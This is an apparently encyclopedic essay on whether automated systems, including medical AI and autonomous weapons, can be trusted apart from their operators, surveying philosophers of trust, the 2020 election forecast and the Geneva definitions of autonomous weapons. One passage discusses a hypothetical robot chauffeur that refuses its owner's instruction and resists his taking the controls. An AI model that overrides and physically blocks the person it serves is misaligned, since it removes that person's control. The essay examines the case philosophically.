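# Whether an automated system can be trusted apart from the people who operate it, and the case of autonomous weapons

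## What it means to trust the system rather than its operator

An automated system is a machine or program that produces a result, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a choice of target, without a person working out that result. Doctors, courts and armed forces act on such results. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who does so can trust the system itself, or only the people who build it, run it and answer for it. The disagreement matters in practice wherever nobody checks each result before it takes effect. The hardest case is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves once a person has activated them.

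In an easier case from medicine, a nurse photographs a mole on a patient's back, and a program that classifies skin images returns a high score for melanoma. No dermatologist has looked at the mole. The patient has to decide whether to have it cut out. If she says she trusts the result, she might mean any of four things.

She might trust the output, meaning this score for this mole. She might trust the system, meaning the program's performance across all the moles people are likely to photograph. She might trust the operator, who runs the system and uses or passes on its output. Here the operator is the nurse, who has to focus the camera, attach the image to the right record and notice when a score makes no sense. Or she might trust the organisations behind both, namely the company that developed and tested the program and the hospital that bought it, trained the nurse and will have to answer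 for a mistake.

A program's reliability is separate from the accuracy of any one result, the care of its operator and the conscientiousness of its maker. A good program will sometimes misread a mole, and a bad one will sometimes get it right by luck. A program trained on the wrong pictures is unreliable even when a careful nurse operates it. A conscientious company may test its product thoroughly and then sell it to clinics whose patients are very different from the people in the tests.

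### Taking the operator away

Trust rests on the system rather than its operator if it would still be justified after the operator was replaced or removed and the system stayed the same. Continued trust isn't enough to show this, because people may go on trusting a machine out of habit long after the person who made it safe to use has left.

People can go on trusting a pocket calculator whoever owns it. The case is less clear for a program that assesses photographs of skin. If any nurse gets equally good results with it after a day's training, trust in the program doesn't depend on one person's skill. It may still depend on having an operator, because somebody has to throw out the blurred photographs. That dependence would show only if the operator were removed rather than replaced.

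A system sometimes depends on people who are not its operators and whom nobody has noticed. Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a taxonomy of trust for probabilistic machine learning*, cite a model for detecting cancerous skin lesions that had inadvertently learned from surgical ink, the marks that doctors draw on the skin around a lesion. They expect such a model to do badly where an expert has not already, in effect, made the diagnosis by marking the lesion. Part of the model's apparent accuracy came from the doctors who drew the marks. A patient who trusted the model because of its record on marked lesions would unknowingly be trusting those doctors, and would have no reason to extend that trust to an unmarked mole.

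The test removes the operator but leaves the developer, the people or organisation that designed, trained and tested the system. Passing therefore shows only that a program is independent of its operators. It may still need a company to repair it when cameras change.

### Reliance and trust

So far "trust" has meant any readiness to act on a result. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in her 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust* that this combines two different attitudes. A woman might count on a shelf to hold her books and on a friend who has promised to look after her cat. If the shelf collapses, she is only disappointed, but if the friend goes to the beach instead, she is betrayed, because the friend owed her something and the shelf did not.

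To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, without thinking that it owes one anything. Trust is reliance plus something more, and one can rely on a person, as well as a thing, without trusting them. Baier's example was Immanuel Kant, whose daily habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Baier thought the extra element in trust was dependence on another's good will. Later philosophers have proposed other candidates, and whether a machine could ever supply this element depends a good deal on which account is right.

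Three further terms come up constantly. Trustworthiness means the properties of a person or system that make trust in it deserved, whether or not anyone does trust it. Appropriate trust matches what the system can in fact do in the conditions in which people use it; how to establish such a match is a large question of its own. Overtrust means trusting a system more than its performance warrants. Suppose that the skin program misses one melanoma in twenty on photographs from a clinic and one in four on photographs from a phone. Someone who treats the two scores alike overtrusts the program at home, even if her confidence in it at the clinic is exactly right. (A philosopher who thinks that nobody can trust a machine would read "trust" in these definitions as "reliance", and they would still work.)

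### How much of a result people decide

Broderick and her four co-authors, who work in statistics, computer science and economics, give good reasons to think that an algorithm's output depends on human choices. They divide the route from a question to a computed answer into four steps: from real-world goals to training data, from the data to a mathematical problem, from the problem to an algorithm, and from the algorithm to code. People make choices at every step, and any of the choices can be wrong. They use "trust" to mean confidence in the quality of the resulting decisions, which is closer to reliance than to Baier's sense of trust. They concentrate on the confidence of informed experts, since other people usually depend on experts to vouch for an analysis.

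Their best worked example is a forecast of the 2020 United States presidential election, which Gelman built with a political science graduate student and a data journalist at *The Economist*. It updated automatically as new polls arrived, so on an ordinary day nobody calculated the published numbers by hand.

The goal was to forecast the vote in November, state by state and nationally. No data about a future election exist, so the team had to choose stand-ins. It used national polls, state polls, economic statistics and past election results, and assumed that these bear on the real question. One worry was that fewer Republicans were answering pollsters, especially in swing states. If so, many polls would lean the same way, and collecting more of them would not help. Some choices at this step are more mundane. In the paper's other example, a study of small loans to poor households, somebody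 had to decide whether a goat in rural Mexico counts as consumption or investment.

Turning the data into a mathematical problem was harder. A forecaster needs to know how strongly polling errors in one state are correlated with those in another. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs, and there have been far too few elections to estimate all those correlations, so the team had to make strong assumptions, some of which were flawed. The model produced predictive intervals (the ranges within which a result should probably fall) that looked implausible, and the team noticed some of the errors only after the forecast had gone live. Other competent people might well have made different choices. The paper describes an experiment in which 29 research teams received the same data and were asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams chose different variables and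 even different kinds of statistical model.

To solve the mathematical problem, the team used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an algorithm that draws a long series of samples from a probability distribution too complicated to calculate exactly. The samples converge on the right answer given enough time, but there is typically no way to compute a bound on the error for a run of any particular length. To check the procedure, the team fixed the model's parameters, simulated public opinion from them, simulated polls with the sample sizes and dates of the 2016 campaign, and looked at whether the fitting procedure roughly recovered the parameters. This check is sensible, but it could not show that real voters follow the model's assumptions, because the simulated voters were generated from those assumptions.

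The last step was to write the code. The team used Stan, an established and well-tested package, for the sampling, and worried more about its own scripts, which prepared the data, set up the matrix of relationships between states and processed the results. Months before the election, the forecast gave Joe Biden a chance of over 90 per cent of winning the electoral college, which seemed too confident to the team. They rechecked the code, refitted the model leaving out one state's polls at a time, and found bugs in the code and faults in how the model linked the states. Outside readers, who could download the data and code, also found problems. After a couple of weeks of testing, the team released an improved model, with a correction note on the magazine's site.

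In November the forecast got 48 of 50 states right, and both the popular and the electoral vote margins fell inside its 90 per cent intervals. The state count makes the forecast look somewhat better than it was, because only five states changed hands between 2016 and 2020, and copying the 2016 results would have got 45 right. Biden also did worse than the forecast in almost every state, because the polls were off by about 2.5 percentage points across the country. The model allowed for a shared polling error of that kind but didn't predict its direction, and a single election is weak evidence of whether it allowed for the right amount.

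None of this settles whether trust has to go to the people. Engineers choose every beam in a bridge, yet a driver can cross it without thinking about them. The operator-removal test depends on whether anyone has to keep making choices once the system is in use, and with the forecast somebody did. If the team had stopped work in June 2020 and left the program to take in new polls, the site would have kept publishing numbers that its makers came to think overconfident. Readers in October had better grounds for confidence than readers in June because people had kept checking the forecast and improving it.

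### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This is close to the definition in the United States Department of Defense's directive, which covers systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The American definition also includes operator-supervised weapons, where a person watches and can step in, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980 that searches for, tracks and fires on incoming threats with no operator input during the engagement. Navies have used it and similar guns mainly against missiles and aircraft,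 in places with few civilians.

Diplomats in Geneva have worked for more than a decade to define autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. A December 2025 draft from the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), *Rolling text* (2025), described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

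In September 2026 the treaty's 128 member states agreed on a final, non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Shortly before the text was adopted, the chair explained that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of" and not on its purpose or primary function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. A weapon with an autonomous mode would therefore seem to count even if its makers meant that mode only as a backup. The chair also distinguished between targets that military personnel have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation, and a category of targets within which the system decides what to attack. A weapon that chooses within a category still meets the definition. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained to Reuters that states had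 substantially diluted the text in the last hours of the talks.

Remotely piloted drones, decision-support software and autonomous weapons leave different decisions to people, as the example of a truck on a road shows. With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the truck through a camera, decides that it is a military target and fires. The drone is not an autonomous weapon even if it flies most of its route on autopilot. With decision-support software, a program flags the truck as a likely target and an officer decides what to do about it. Sari distinguishes such software from autonomous weapons because it informs a decision to use force but does not apply force itself. With an autonomous weapon, an operator tells the system to look for enemy vehicles that match certain parameters, and the weapon searches the area, matches the truck to the profile and attacks it. According to an explainer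 on the Geneva talks by the Turkish news site Anews, the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

People are still involved in this last case. Sari argues that target selection is never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, because a human being has chosen the category of target, which fits well with what Broderick and colleagues found in statistics. But nobody has chosen this particular truck. A hospital patient has to imagine the system without its operator, whereas this weapon is designed to work without one, and the soldiers and civilians near the road bear the consequences of whatever it does.

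Philosophers hold three main views about what can be trusted when people operate an automated system. The first is that people can rely on machines but can trust only other people, so talk of trusting a system is either a mistake or shorthand for trusting those who build it, run it and answer for it. The second is that a machine can itself deserve trust, because it can meet whatever conditions trust adds to reliance. The third is that the object of trust is the people and the machine together, and it makes little sense to ask about either one alone.

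## The view that only people can be trusted

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The group wanted people to be able to trust the designers and organisations behind AI systems, the wider arrangements in which people use them, and the technology itself. Several philosophers agreed about the people and the arrangements but argued that we can only rely on a machine, not trust it, however good it gets.

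### Feelings and responsibility

*In AI We Trust*, by the philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), sets out the argument most fully. Ryan sorts philosophers' accounts of trust into rational, affective and normative ones. If A trusts B to do something, then on a rational account A predicts from the evidence that B will do it, and B's reasons don't matter. On an affective account, A also expects B to act out of goodwill towards her. On a normative account, A thinks that B ought to do it and would be answerable to her for failing.

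All these accounts require A to be confident that B will do something, to believe that B is competent to do it, and to be vulnerable if B fails to. Ryan thinks these conditions can hold when B is a machine. A passenger who gets into a self-driving car is usually confident that it will take her home, it may well be competent to do so, and she could be badly hurt if it isn't. Many people lack confidence in AI, but people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too.

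The affective and normative accounts also require that B be able to betray A and act from the right motive. Ryan takes the affective account from Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that the trusted person must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. A friend who keeps a secret only because he would get into trouble for telling it doesn't meet this condition. According to Ryan, a machine doesn't meet it either, because it has no feelings and so nothing matters to it. Programmers can give a machine goals, or make it imitate concern, without making it care whether it lets anyone down.

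The normative account requires that B can understand what A expects, can decide whether to do it, and can fairly be blamed. Suppose a man asks you to keep secret that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. You should break his trust and call the police, and anyone he trusts in the normative sense must be able to see that. Ryan denies that AI can be morally responsible in this way. He thinks a system's designers and users must answer for its decisions, even those the designers didn't foresee.

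A machine meets the conditions of the rational account, but Ryan says this account describes only reliance. He borrows an example from Nancy Potter of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict and rely on his behaviour, but if they know why he behaves well, he can disappoint them but not betray them, because they never trusted him. Ryan also draws on Onora O'Neill, who pointed out that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but may reasonably differ over whether to trust him. For example, people sometimes make peace treaties with enemies who have broken their word before.

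If confident prediction is one kind of trust, people can trust machines in that way, and Ryan has shown only that they can't trust them in the other ways. O'Neill's point shows that trusting a person is often more than predicting from his record, but not that prediction never amounts to trust. The employer is a better example, because he is a person and his staff have excellent evidence about him, yet most people would hesitate to say that his staff trust him.

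### Agency, responsiveness and promises

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), Joshua Hatherley reaches the same conclusion by comparing a thief with a patient. Stan, the thief, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month, and his burglary depends on her doing it again. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, goes to the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she will help. Like Kant's neighbours, Stan relies on someone who isn't acting for his sake and owes him nothing, whereas Brendan trusts his doctor.

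A diagnostic program is less fit to be trusted than Jane, because it isn't an agent. It has no motives, so it cannot have the right ones, and it cannot bear an obligation. If it misses a cancer, people blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley thinks trusting such a program makes no more sense than trusting the sun to rise.

He also quotes Russell Hardin, a political theorist who based trust on interests rather than affection. Hardin said he would not trust a fully programmed automaton, even one programmed to discover and serve his interests. He wanted the person he trusted to take account of his interests because they were his. This also helps Ryan, since Hardin's own account of trust required more than the rational account Ryan rejects, on which motives don't matter at all.

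Hatherley thinks that programs' lack of agency will matter more as they improve. A patient whose doctor uses a thermometer trusts the doctor who reads it. If a program diagnosed better than doctors, they would have a duty to defer to it, and the patient would depend on something that could neither care about her nor owe her anything. In his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2023) rejects the cardiologist Eric Topol's prediction that AI will restore trust between doctors and patients by giving them more time together. He may overstate the loss. A doctor who accepts a program's diagnosis still has to explain it, treat the patient and notice when something is going wrong, and the patient can trust the doctor to do these things.

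Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, starts from what trust is for. People need one another's help and are vulnerable when they don't get it. Telling a friend "I'm counting on you" gives her an extra reason to do what she said she would. In a piece for general readers, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, he points out that this doesn't work on a car, which is just as likely to break down whether or not its driver counts on it, and that YouTube won't recommend better videos to people who trust it.

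Al can use this to explain why people can trust dogs and hospitals but not software. A dog can respond to its owner's trust, and so can the people who work in a hospital. He even says that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust would not be trustworthy if it delivered perfect care. His account fits less well when the trusted person doesn't know about the trust, as when a patient trusts a pathologist who has no idea who she is. Al could reply that the pathologist knows patients in general are counting on him, which seems enough to affect how carefully he works.

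In *No One Should Trust AI* (2018), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party can't be certain what the other will do but believes its promises. She describes AI as a set of techniques for building software and says people are not its peers. Requiring trust to be between peers is the weaker part of her case, because Baier gave an important place to infants' trust in their parents, who are hardly their peers.

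Bryson also argues that nobody should need to trust a machine, because engineers can build one so that people know how likely it is to do its task and who is at fault when it fails. She sums up her related research with Paul Rauwolf by saying that the more you know, the less you need to trust. She wants developers to record who wrote the code, when and why, and which data and software libraries they used. She also wants them to document their tests, monitor the system in use, and pay for any damage unless they can prove that they took proper care. She thinks this is feasible because, when she wrote, the world had learned within a week of every fatal driverless-car crash what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did. She adds that people have held banks and governments to account for centuries without being able to inspect the brains of those who run them.

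Records like these are most useful after an accident. Before one, the developers may not know what their system has learned, as with the skin-lesion model that had learned to respond to surgical ink. A patient with an unmarked mole would have had to act without the knowledge that makes trust unnecessary, so she would have needed to trust somebody. Bryson would say she should trust the institutions that built and tested the program.

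These arguments draw on earlier work on trust between people. Ryan and Hatherley take the idea of goodwill from Baier, and both use Jones's idea of being moved by someone's dependence. Al builds on Jones's work on trustworthiness. The idea that trust involves an obligation is closest to Katherine Hawley's account, in which trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. On this account, Stan doesn't trust Jane, because she never committed to leaving at nine. Bryson's discussion of promises is close to this view, though she doesn't mention Hawley.

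### Whether talk of trust lets people off

Ryan, Al and Bryson make a conceptual claim, that trusting a machine is a category mistake because machines are not the kind of thing that can be trusted. They also make a practical claim, that talk of trusting machines shifts responsibility away from the people who make and use them. The two claims often appear together but need different support.

One practical worry is that companies will avoid responsibility by blaming their systems. Ryan imagines that faulty driving software causes a crash and the manufacturer denies responsibility because the car makes its own decisions. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt parody this kind of excuse, in which a company admits it built a system but says the system then "learned stuff" and is out of the company's control. Bryson is especially worried about treating AI systems as legal persons. Laws deter people because people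 suffer when they lose their liberty, property or standing, and nobody knows how to build a machine that such losses would deter. A company that could name its software as the guilty party would have what she calls "the ultimate shell company". Al adds that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn won't change how it navigates, but blaming its developers might.

This worry could be justified even if the conceptual claim were false and people could trust machines, because a company could still exploit that trust to avoid blame. The practical claim depends only on the premise that a machine can't answer for the harm it does, so that any responsibility assigned to it is lost. Ryan uses the same premise to show that machines fail the normative account, which may be why the two claims seem inseparable. His argument about feelings has no bearing on who should pay for the crash.

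Even if the conceptual claim is true, talking about trusting machines may do no harm. People say the sun rises without getting their astronomy wrong, and an engineer who says she trusts a sensor may still know which supplier to call when it breaks.

The practical claim has less evidence behind it than its supporters suggest. Trusting one party doesn't usually release another from responsibility. A patient who trusts a nurse, for example, can still sue the hospital. The European guidelines call for trustworthy AI, but they also call for mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability for AI systems, and Ryan quotes that passage with approval. He reports that makers of self-driving vehicles were accepting responsibility during testing, and conjectures that they would probably stop if they could blame the software. He gives no case in which calling a system "trustworthy" helped its developer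 escape blame.

Ryan and Hatherley both want to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Hatherley notes that Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European expert group, also doubted that AI systems are proper objects of trust. But it isn't clear that changing the word would help, because a program that rejected every loan application from one neighbourhood might still be reliable. *Keep Trusting*, a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, proposes keeping the notion of trustworthy AI to cover the ethical aspects of how people design and use these systems. Ryan could answer that people made the choices behind the loan program, so "untrustworthy" properly describes the lender.

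### Ropes, clocks and a dispute about words

Climbers say they trust a rope, and nobody thinks they are misusing the word. If usage decides what "trust" means, it seems people can trust many kinds of equipment, including software.

Defenders of the view can accept that people speak of trusting objects and deny that this matters. A climber who says "I trust this rope" means only that she relies on it, but a woman who says that she relies on her husband has not said that she trusts him. Baier contrasted a shelf with a friend, and Joel Hanhart and Anat Zohar's *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) similarly contrasts a bridge with a colleague, since only the colleague can betray us by breaking a commitment.

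Clocks raise a harder problem, because we both expect a clock to keep time and think that it should. Kelp and Simion (2025) argue that anything with a function is subject to such norms. A heart should pump blood, and there are likewise facts about what an AI system should do. If they are right, the "ought" in the normative account applies to more than people. A defender of the account can reply that trust requires an "ought" whose breach wrongs someone, and that a heart that stops has malfunctioned without wronging anyone. This describes betrayal fairly, but it assumes that trust requires the possibility of betrayal, and someone who thinks she trusts her clock has no reason to grant that.

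The two sides may be using "trust" to mean different things. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports that technical researchers most commonly use the word to mean that a system reliably does what its designers built it to do, as shown by a technical evaluation. Ryan and Hatherley would agree that such a system is reliable. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, attributes the lack of an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" to four different worldviews. *Caveat Usor*, a conference abstract, treats trust as a cluster of related attitudes. Some of them require feelings or a moral standing that current AI systems lack, while others, such as no longer questioning whether something is working, do not. If that is right, the claim that nobody can trust a machine is true of some kinds of trust and false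 of others. *Medical AI* (2024), a reply to Hatherley in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, similarly objects that medical AI could be trustworthy under at least one account of trust between agents.

Hanhart and Zohar accept that the quarrel may be "one of words" but argue that the choice of words has consequences. They adopt a definition of trust that doesn't require the machine to have commitments. A doctor trusts an algorithm, on this definition, if she relies on it and checks less on whatever makes it reliable. Medical educators propose to teach "calibrated trust" in such algorithms, but Hanhart and Zohar say that if trust means checking less, these courses would teach the attitude they are meant to guard against. They would instead have doctors calibrate their reliance case by case and trust only people who can answer for what they say. A radiologist may be unable to explain why a nodule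 looks malignant to her, but her colleagues can question her, argue with her and hold her responsible.

So the dispute is partly about words. The critics of Ryan and Hatherley mostly don't claim that today's diagnostic programs feel goodwill or deserve punishment. They disagree with Ryan and Hatherley about whether the difference between a program and a colleague is worth marking with a separate word. That depends on whether people who use "trust" for both check too little or blame the wrong party, and conceptual arguments can't show that they do.

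A view that rules out trusting machines also seems to rule out distrusting them, yet people have good reason to warn one another about bad ones. Alberto Giubilini, a philosopher writing on an Oxford ethics blog, deals with this by distinguishing two senses of trust. In one sense, the right attitude to AI is cautious distrust, because its output isn't reliable enough. In the other, tools are only means to our ends, and we can neither trust nor distrust them. Duncan Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, uses something close to the first sense when he argues that generative AI is an unsafe source of information, meaning roughly that even when its answer is true, it could easily have given a false one. A more reliable system might escape Pritchard's objection, but Hatherley's would apply even to a program that never made a mistake.

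### Feeling betrayed by a machine

Al considers the objection that some people have attitudes of trust towards AI, and that philosophers who say otherwise deny their experience. Alessio Tacca, of the University of Tasmania, says that accounts of trust that require the trusted party to be an agent preserve the ethical features of trust but misrepresent how people engage with AI. He thinks it is still an open problem whether we can truly trust these systems or only rely on them.

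Ryan discusses an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a humanoid robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife has to get to hospital quickly, so he tells Johnny to drive through a red light. Johnny refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and resists when Tavani tries to take the controls. Tavani says he would feel let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse Johnny of betrayal, because its programming left it no alternative. Ryan concludes that Tavani had placed more trust in Johnny than it warranted, and that disappointment is the only fitting response.

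Ryan replies that a feeling can be real without being appropriate. Elizabeth Cargile Williams (2023) says the same about anger in *Rage Against the Machine*. She thinks our anger at a machine does not make it responsible so long as it can't reason with us about moral norms. Such feelings may also depend on how a machine looks. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes research linking people's aversion to betrayal with how much agency they perceive in an AI system, and suggests that designers could increase or reduce that perception. Joseph Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, explains why people are easily misled. Certain displays of emotion reliably indicate trustworthiness in human beings, so people judge by them, but designers of sociable AI systems can produce the displays without whatever underlies them in a person.

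This is a good reply, but it weakens the conceptual claim, because misplaced trust is still trust. If Tavani really trusted Johnny, then trusting a machine is possible, and the mistake is to think the machine deserves it. Ryan seems inconsistent when he says that AI lacks the capacity to be trusted and also warns people against trusting it. He would do better to keep only the warning. Donati (2025), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions*, takes a position in between, arguing against completely dismissing trust in autonomous agents as misplaced and against using frameworks of "genuine" trust to describe it.

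### Machines that might qualify

In 2020 Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and set aside general AI as speculative. Al's conclusion is also about narrow systems. Neither claims that no machine could ever deserve trust. Brennan Jacoby, a philosopher interviewed for the Appraise Network's *Navigating trust in AI* (2024), says an AI could be trustworthy or untrustworthy if it learned social norms well enough to become a responsible member of the moral community. Williams leaves the same possibility open for machines that can reason with us and help shape our norms, though in 2023 she thought ChatGPT could only pretend to do this.

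A chatbot that writes letters, debugs code and discusses symptoms is not narrow in Ryan's sense, but his argument does not depend on how many tasks a system can do. A program could do everything an office worker does and still have no feelings and bear no responsibility for what it does.

Al's condition may be easier to satisfy. A developer could train a chatbot to check its work again whenever a user writes that she is counting on it. Her trust would then change what the chatbot did, as it would change what a friend did, and retraining in response to users' complaints might change its behavior further. Al would have to say what the chatbot still lacked. If he said that it doesn't understand her or doesn't care, he would be relying on conditions like Ryan's.

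Some of those conditions are easier to check than others. People could learn a good deal about whether a machine grasps obligations by arguing with it, watching whether it keeps its commitments, and seeing how it responds to blame. Establishing that it feels goodwill seems much harder. Ryan already treats a machine's emotional reactions as imitation, so better behaviour would not persuade him. Someone who holds an affective account might therefore have to keep refusing to trust a machine that did feel goodwill, because nothing it did could show this.

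## The view that a machine can itself be trusted

Philosophers who think people can trust today's machines mostly deny that trust always requires feelings or moral responsibility. Some define trusting a machine as no longer questioning or checking it. Others base their account of trust on what the machine is for.

### Trust without questioning

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust a thing to do something is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do it. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes examines the ground before each step, but on firm ground she walks along thinking about something else. She relies on the ground in both places, but on Nguyen's account she trusts only the firm ground.

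The attitude has two levels. The person accepts straight away that the thing will work, and she tends to dismiss doubts about accepting it. Nguyen borrows this structure from Richard Holton's account of resolutions, in which someone who resolves to give up smoking intends not to smoke and also intends not to let anything change that intention.

This kind of trust is compatible with a good deal of questioning. Nguyen trusts his online calendar because he goes to the events it lists without checking them. If it listed a lecture at four in the morning, he could check that entry and still trust the calendar about the rest. He also imagines Esi, a memory researcher who studies how memory fails but never doubts what she had for breakfast. She trusts her memory because she acts on particular memories without question. Similarly, a radiologist could publish papers on a diagnostic program's mistakes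 and still trust the program, if she acted on each result without questioning it.

A person can rely on an object without trusting it. A beginner halfway up a climbing wall relies on the rope to keep her alive but can't stop worrying about it, while an experienced climber trusts the rope and doesn't think about it at all. Nguyen accepts Baier's idea that a feeling of betrayal is a sign of trust, and he collects reports of people who felt betrayed by objects. After an earthquake, Betty Berzon wrote that being betrayed by the ground felt like "the ultimate treachery". She still had to rely on the ground, as everybody does, so she must have lost something other than reliance. Nguyen thinks we make the things we trust part of our own agency, so their failure feels like being let down by our own hands or memory. He doesn't think the ground has done anything morally wrong.

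Nguyen has a better argument, which doesn't depend on how people talk about earthquakes. Another driver once lost control and hit his car head-on. Afterwards Nguyen thought as well of other drivers and relied on them as much as before, but he could no longer put them out of his mind. If he had lost his trust in them, as seems natural to say, then trusting people must involve more than relying on them and thinking well of them. Ryan could reply that Nguyen had only lost his peace of mind. But Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one kind of trust among others, so he needn't show that Ryan is wrong about trust that expects goodwill.

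Sanford Goldberg has suggested that someone who feels betrayed by her phone is really blaming the company that made it. Nguyen replies that nobody designed the ground, and that a climber with an old rope asks whether it is still sound after so much use, not what its manufacturer intended. He adds that the makers of some machine-learning systems don't understand how their systems work. The rope is a more convincing example than these systems, because a company can be at fault for selling something it doesn't understand. Its ignorance therefore doesn't show that customers are trusting the product rather than the company.

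Kenneth Boyd (2024), in *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?*, thinks Nguyen's account fits an alarm clock but not a chatbot. He can forget about the clock because it does only what he sets it to do, whereas nobody can predict what a chatbot will write. However, Nguyen also says that people trust newspapers, and nobody knows what will be in tomorrow's paper. To trust the paper, a reader only has to assume that whatever it prints will be true. Many chatbots may not deserve that assumption, but then the problem is that they are inaccurate, rather than that they are unpredictable. Boyd also suggests that someone who thinks everyone is trying to mislead him might trust a chatbot because it has no intentions, though it would still be only as neutral as the material it draws on.

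People can also stop questioning a system that works badly. The staff of a clinic may have used a skin program for so long that they never think about its scores, even for the unmarked moles on which it does poorly, and so they trust it in Nguyen's sense. He would say that what trust is and what grounds someone has for it are separate matters, which is fair, since people trust swindlers too. But if trust is an expectation of goodwill, trusting a swindler is a mistake because he has none. Nguyen's definition doesn't provide a similar way to tell when trust is misplaced, though his explanation of why people need the attitude suggests one. We can't examine everything, so we settle some matters to free our attention for others, and perhaps a thing deserves this trust when leaving it unexamined is a sensible policy. Even so, the attitude makes mistakes harder to correct, because people who have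 it disregard evidence they would otherwise count against the system.

### Trust as relaxed monitoring

In 2021, Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò similarly defined trust in a medical AI system as a doctor's willingness to rely on it without deliberately seeking or processing further information about what it can do. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023), Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues describe how such trust develops. A doctor begins by relying on the system while forming beliefs about its performance, which she revises as she uses it and talks to experts and other users. Once she stops revising them and just relies on the system, she trusts it. If she also believes her trust is justified, she has what Ferrario's group calls reflective trust.

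*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) treats trust as a matter of degree. Its example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses a program to decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob's reliance is appropriate if he follows the program when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong. He manages this, but takes far longer than his colleagues because he reads the program's documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and asks a data engineer to build him an interface for examining the program's technical details. His colleagues get equally good results with less effort, so they trust the program more than he does.

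On this account, trust is not something that a person may or may not add to reliance. It is a measure of how efficiently she relies, and anyone who relies on a thing trusts it to some degree. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò put the idea into mathematics in 2023. In their model, trust falls as monitoring rises, and it increases with what they call the stakes, meaning the gain a person expects from relying on something after allowing for possible losses. Suppose that a correct diagnosis is worth 10 units to Bob and a wrong one costs him 20. If he is 90 per cent confident in the program, he expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If he becomes 95 per cent confident, he expects to gain 8.5. His trust has therefore increased even if hospital rules make him carry out exactly the same checks as before. (This is an odd sense of "stakes", because a costlier mistake would lower them.)

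A doctor might save effort by being careless, so Ferrario also wants reliance to be calibrated, meaning that the system's actual trustworthiness should cause it. He thinks a system is trustworthy if its capabilities, including accuracy, safety and fairness, give people reason to rely on it with little checking. The clinic staff who never think about the skin program trust it highly, but their reliance is not calibrated, because it isn't caused by the program's performance on unmarked moles.

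A critic could say that Ferrario has only described reliance with little monitoring. A doctor with four minutes for each patient may not check a program's output because she has no time. Ferrario can answer that monitoring is only half of his measure. The other half is confidence, and the doctor may have very little confidence in the program. But a man who never tests his smoke alarm may be both lazy and confident, and some people would still hesitate to say that he trusts it. Ferrario would reply that they are assuming trust must be reliance plus an extra ingredient, though philosophers have never agreed what it is. He accepts that trust may matter less between people and machines than many had hoped. This leaves him and Ryan little to disagree about, since Ryan says people can only rely on machines and Ferrario says they do so with varying efficiency.

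Ferrario's account has the advantage of being testable. Researchers could give one group of doctors a standard program and another group a program that also explains its predictions, and see whether the second group gradually checked the predictions less while still relying on them appropriately. The explanations might reduce trust at first, because doctors would spend time reading them. Ferrario admits that nobody has yet tested the quantitative model systematically.

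Hanhart and Zohar, who took their definition of trust from Ferrario's group, give the example of a trainee eye doctor who shouldn't relax her checks when she sees a negative result from IDx-DR. This program screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's review. In its main trial it detected 87.2 per cent of cases and cleared 90.7 per cent of the patients who didn't have the disease. But the chance that a negative result is wrong also depends on how common the disease is, and the researchers had recruited extra patients likely to have it. If the program performs as it did in the trial, nearly 6 per cent of negative results will be wrong when 30 per cent of patients have the disease, and about 1.5 per cent when 10 per cent have it.

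Hanhart and Zohar go too far when they say that the trainee can't use figures about a population to decide whether to rely on this result for this patient. An error rate for similar patients gives her some reason for confidence, the same sort of reason that doctors have for accepting the opinion of a colleague who is usually right. But she needs to know whether her patient is similar to those in the trial, and she won't find out if she has stopped monitoring.

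### Trust in a source of information

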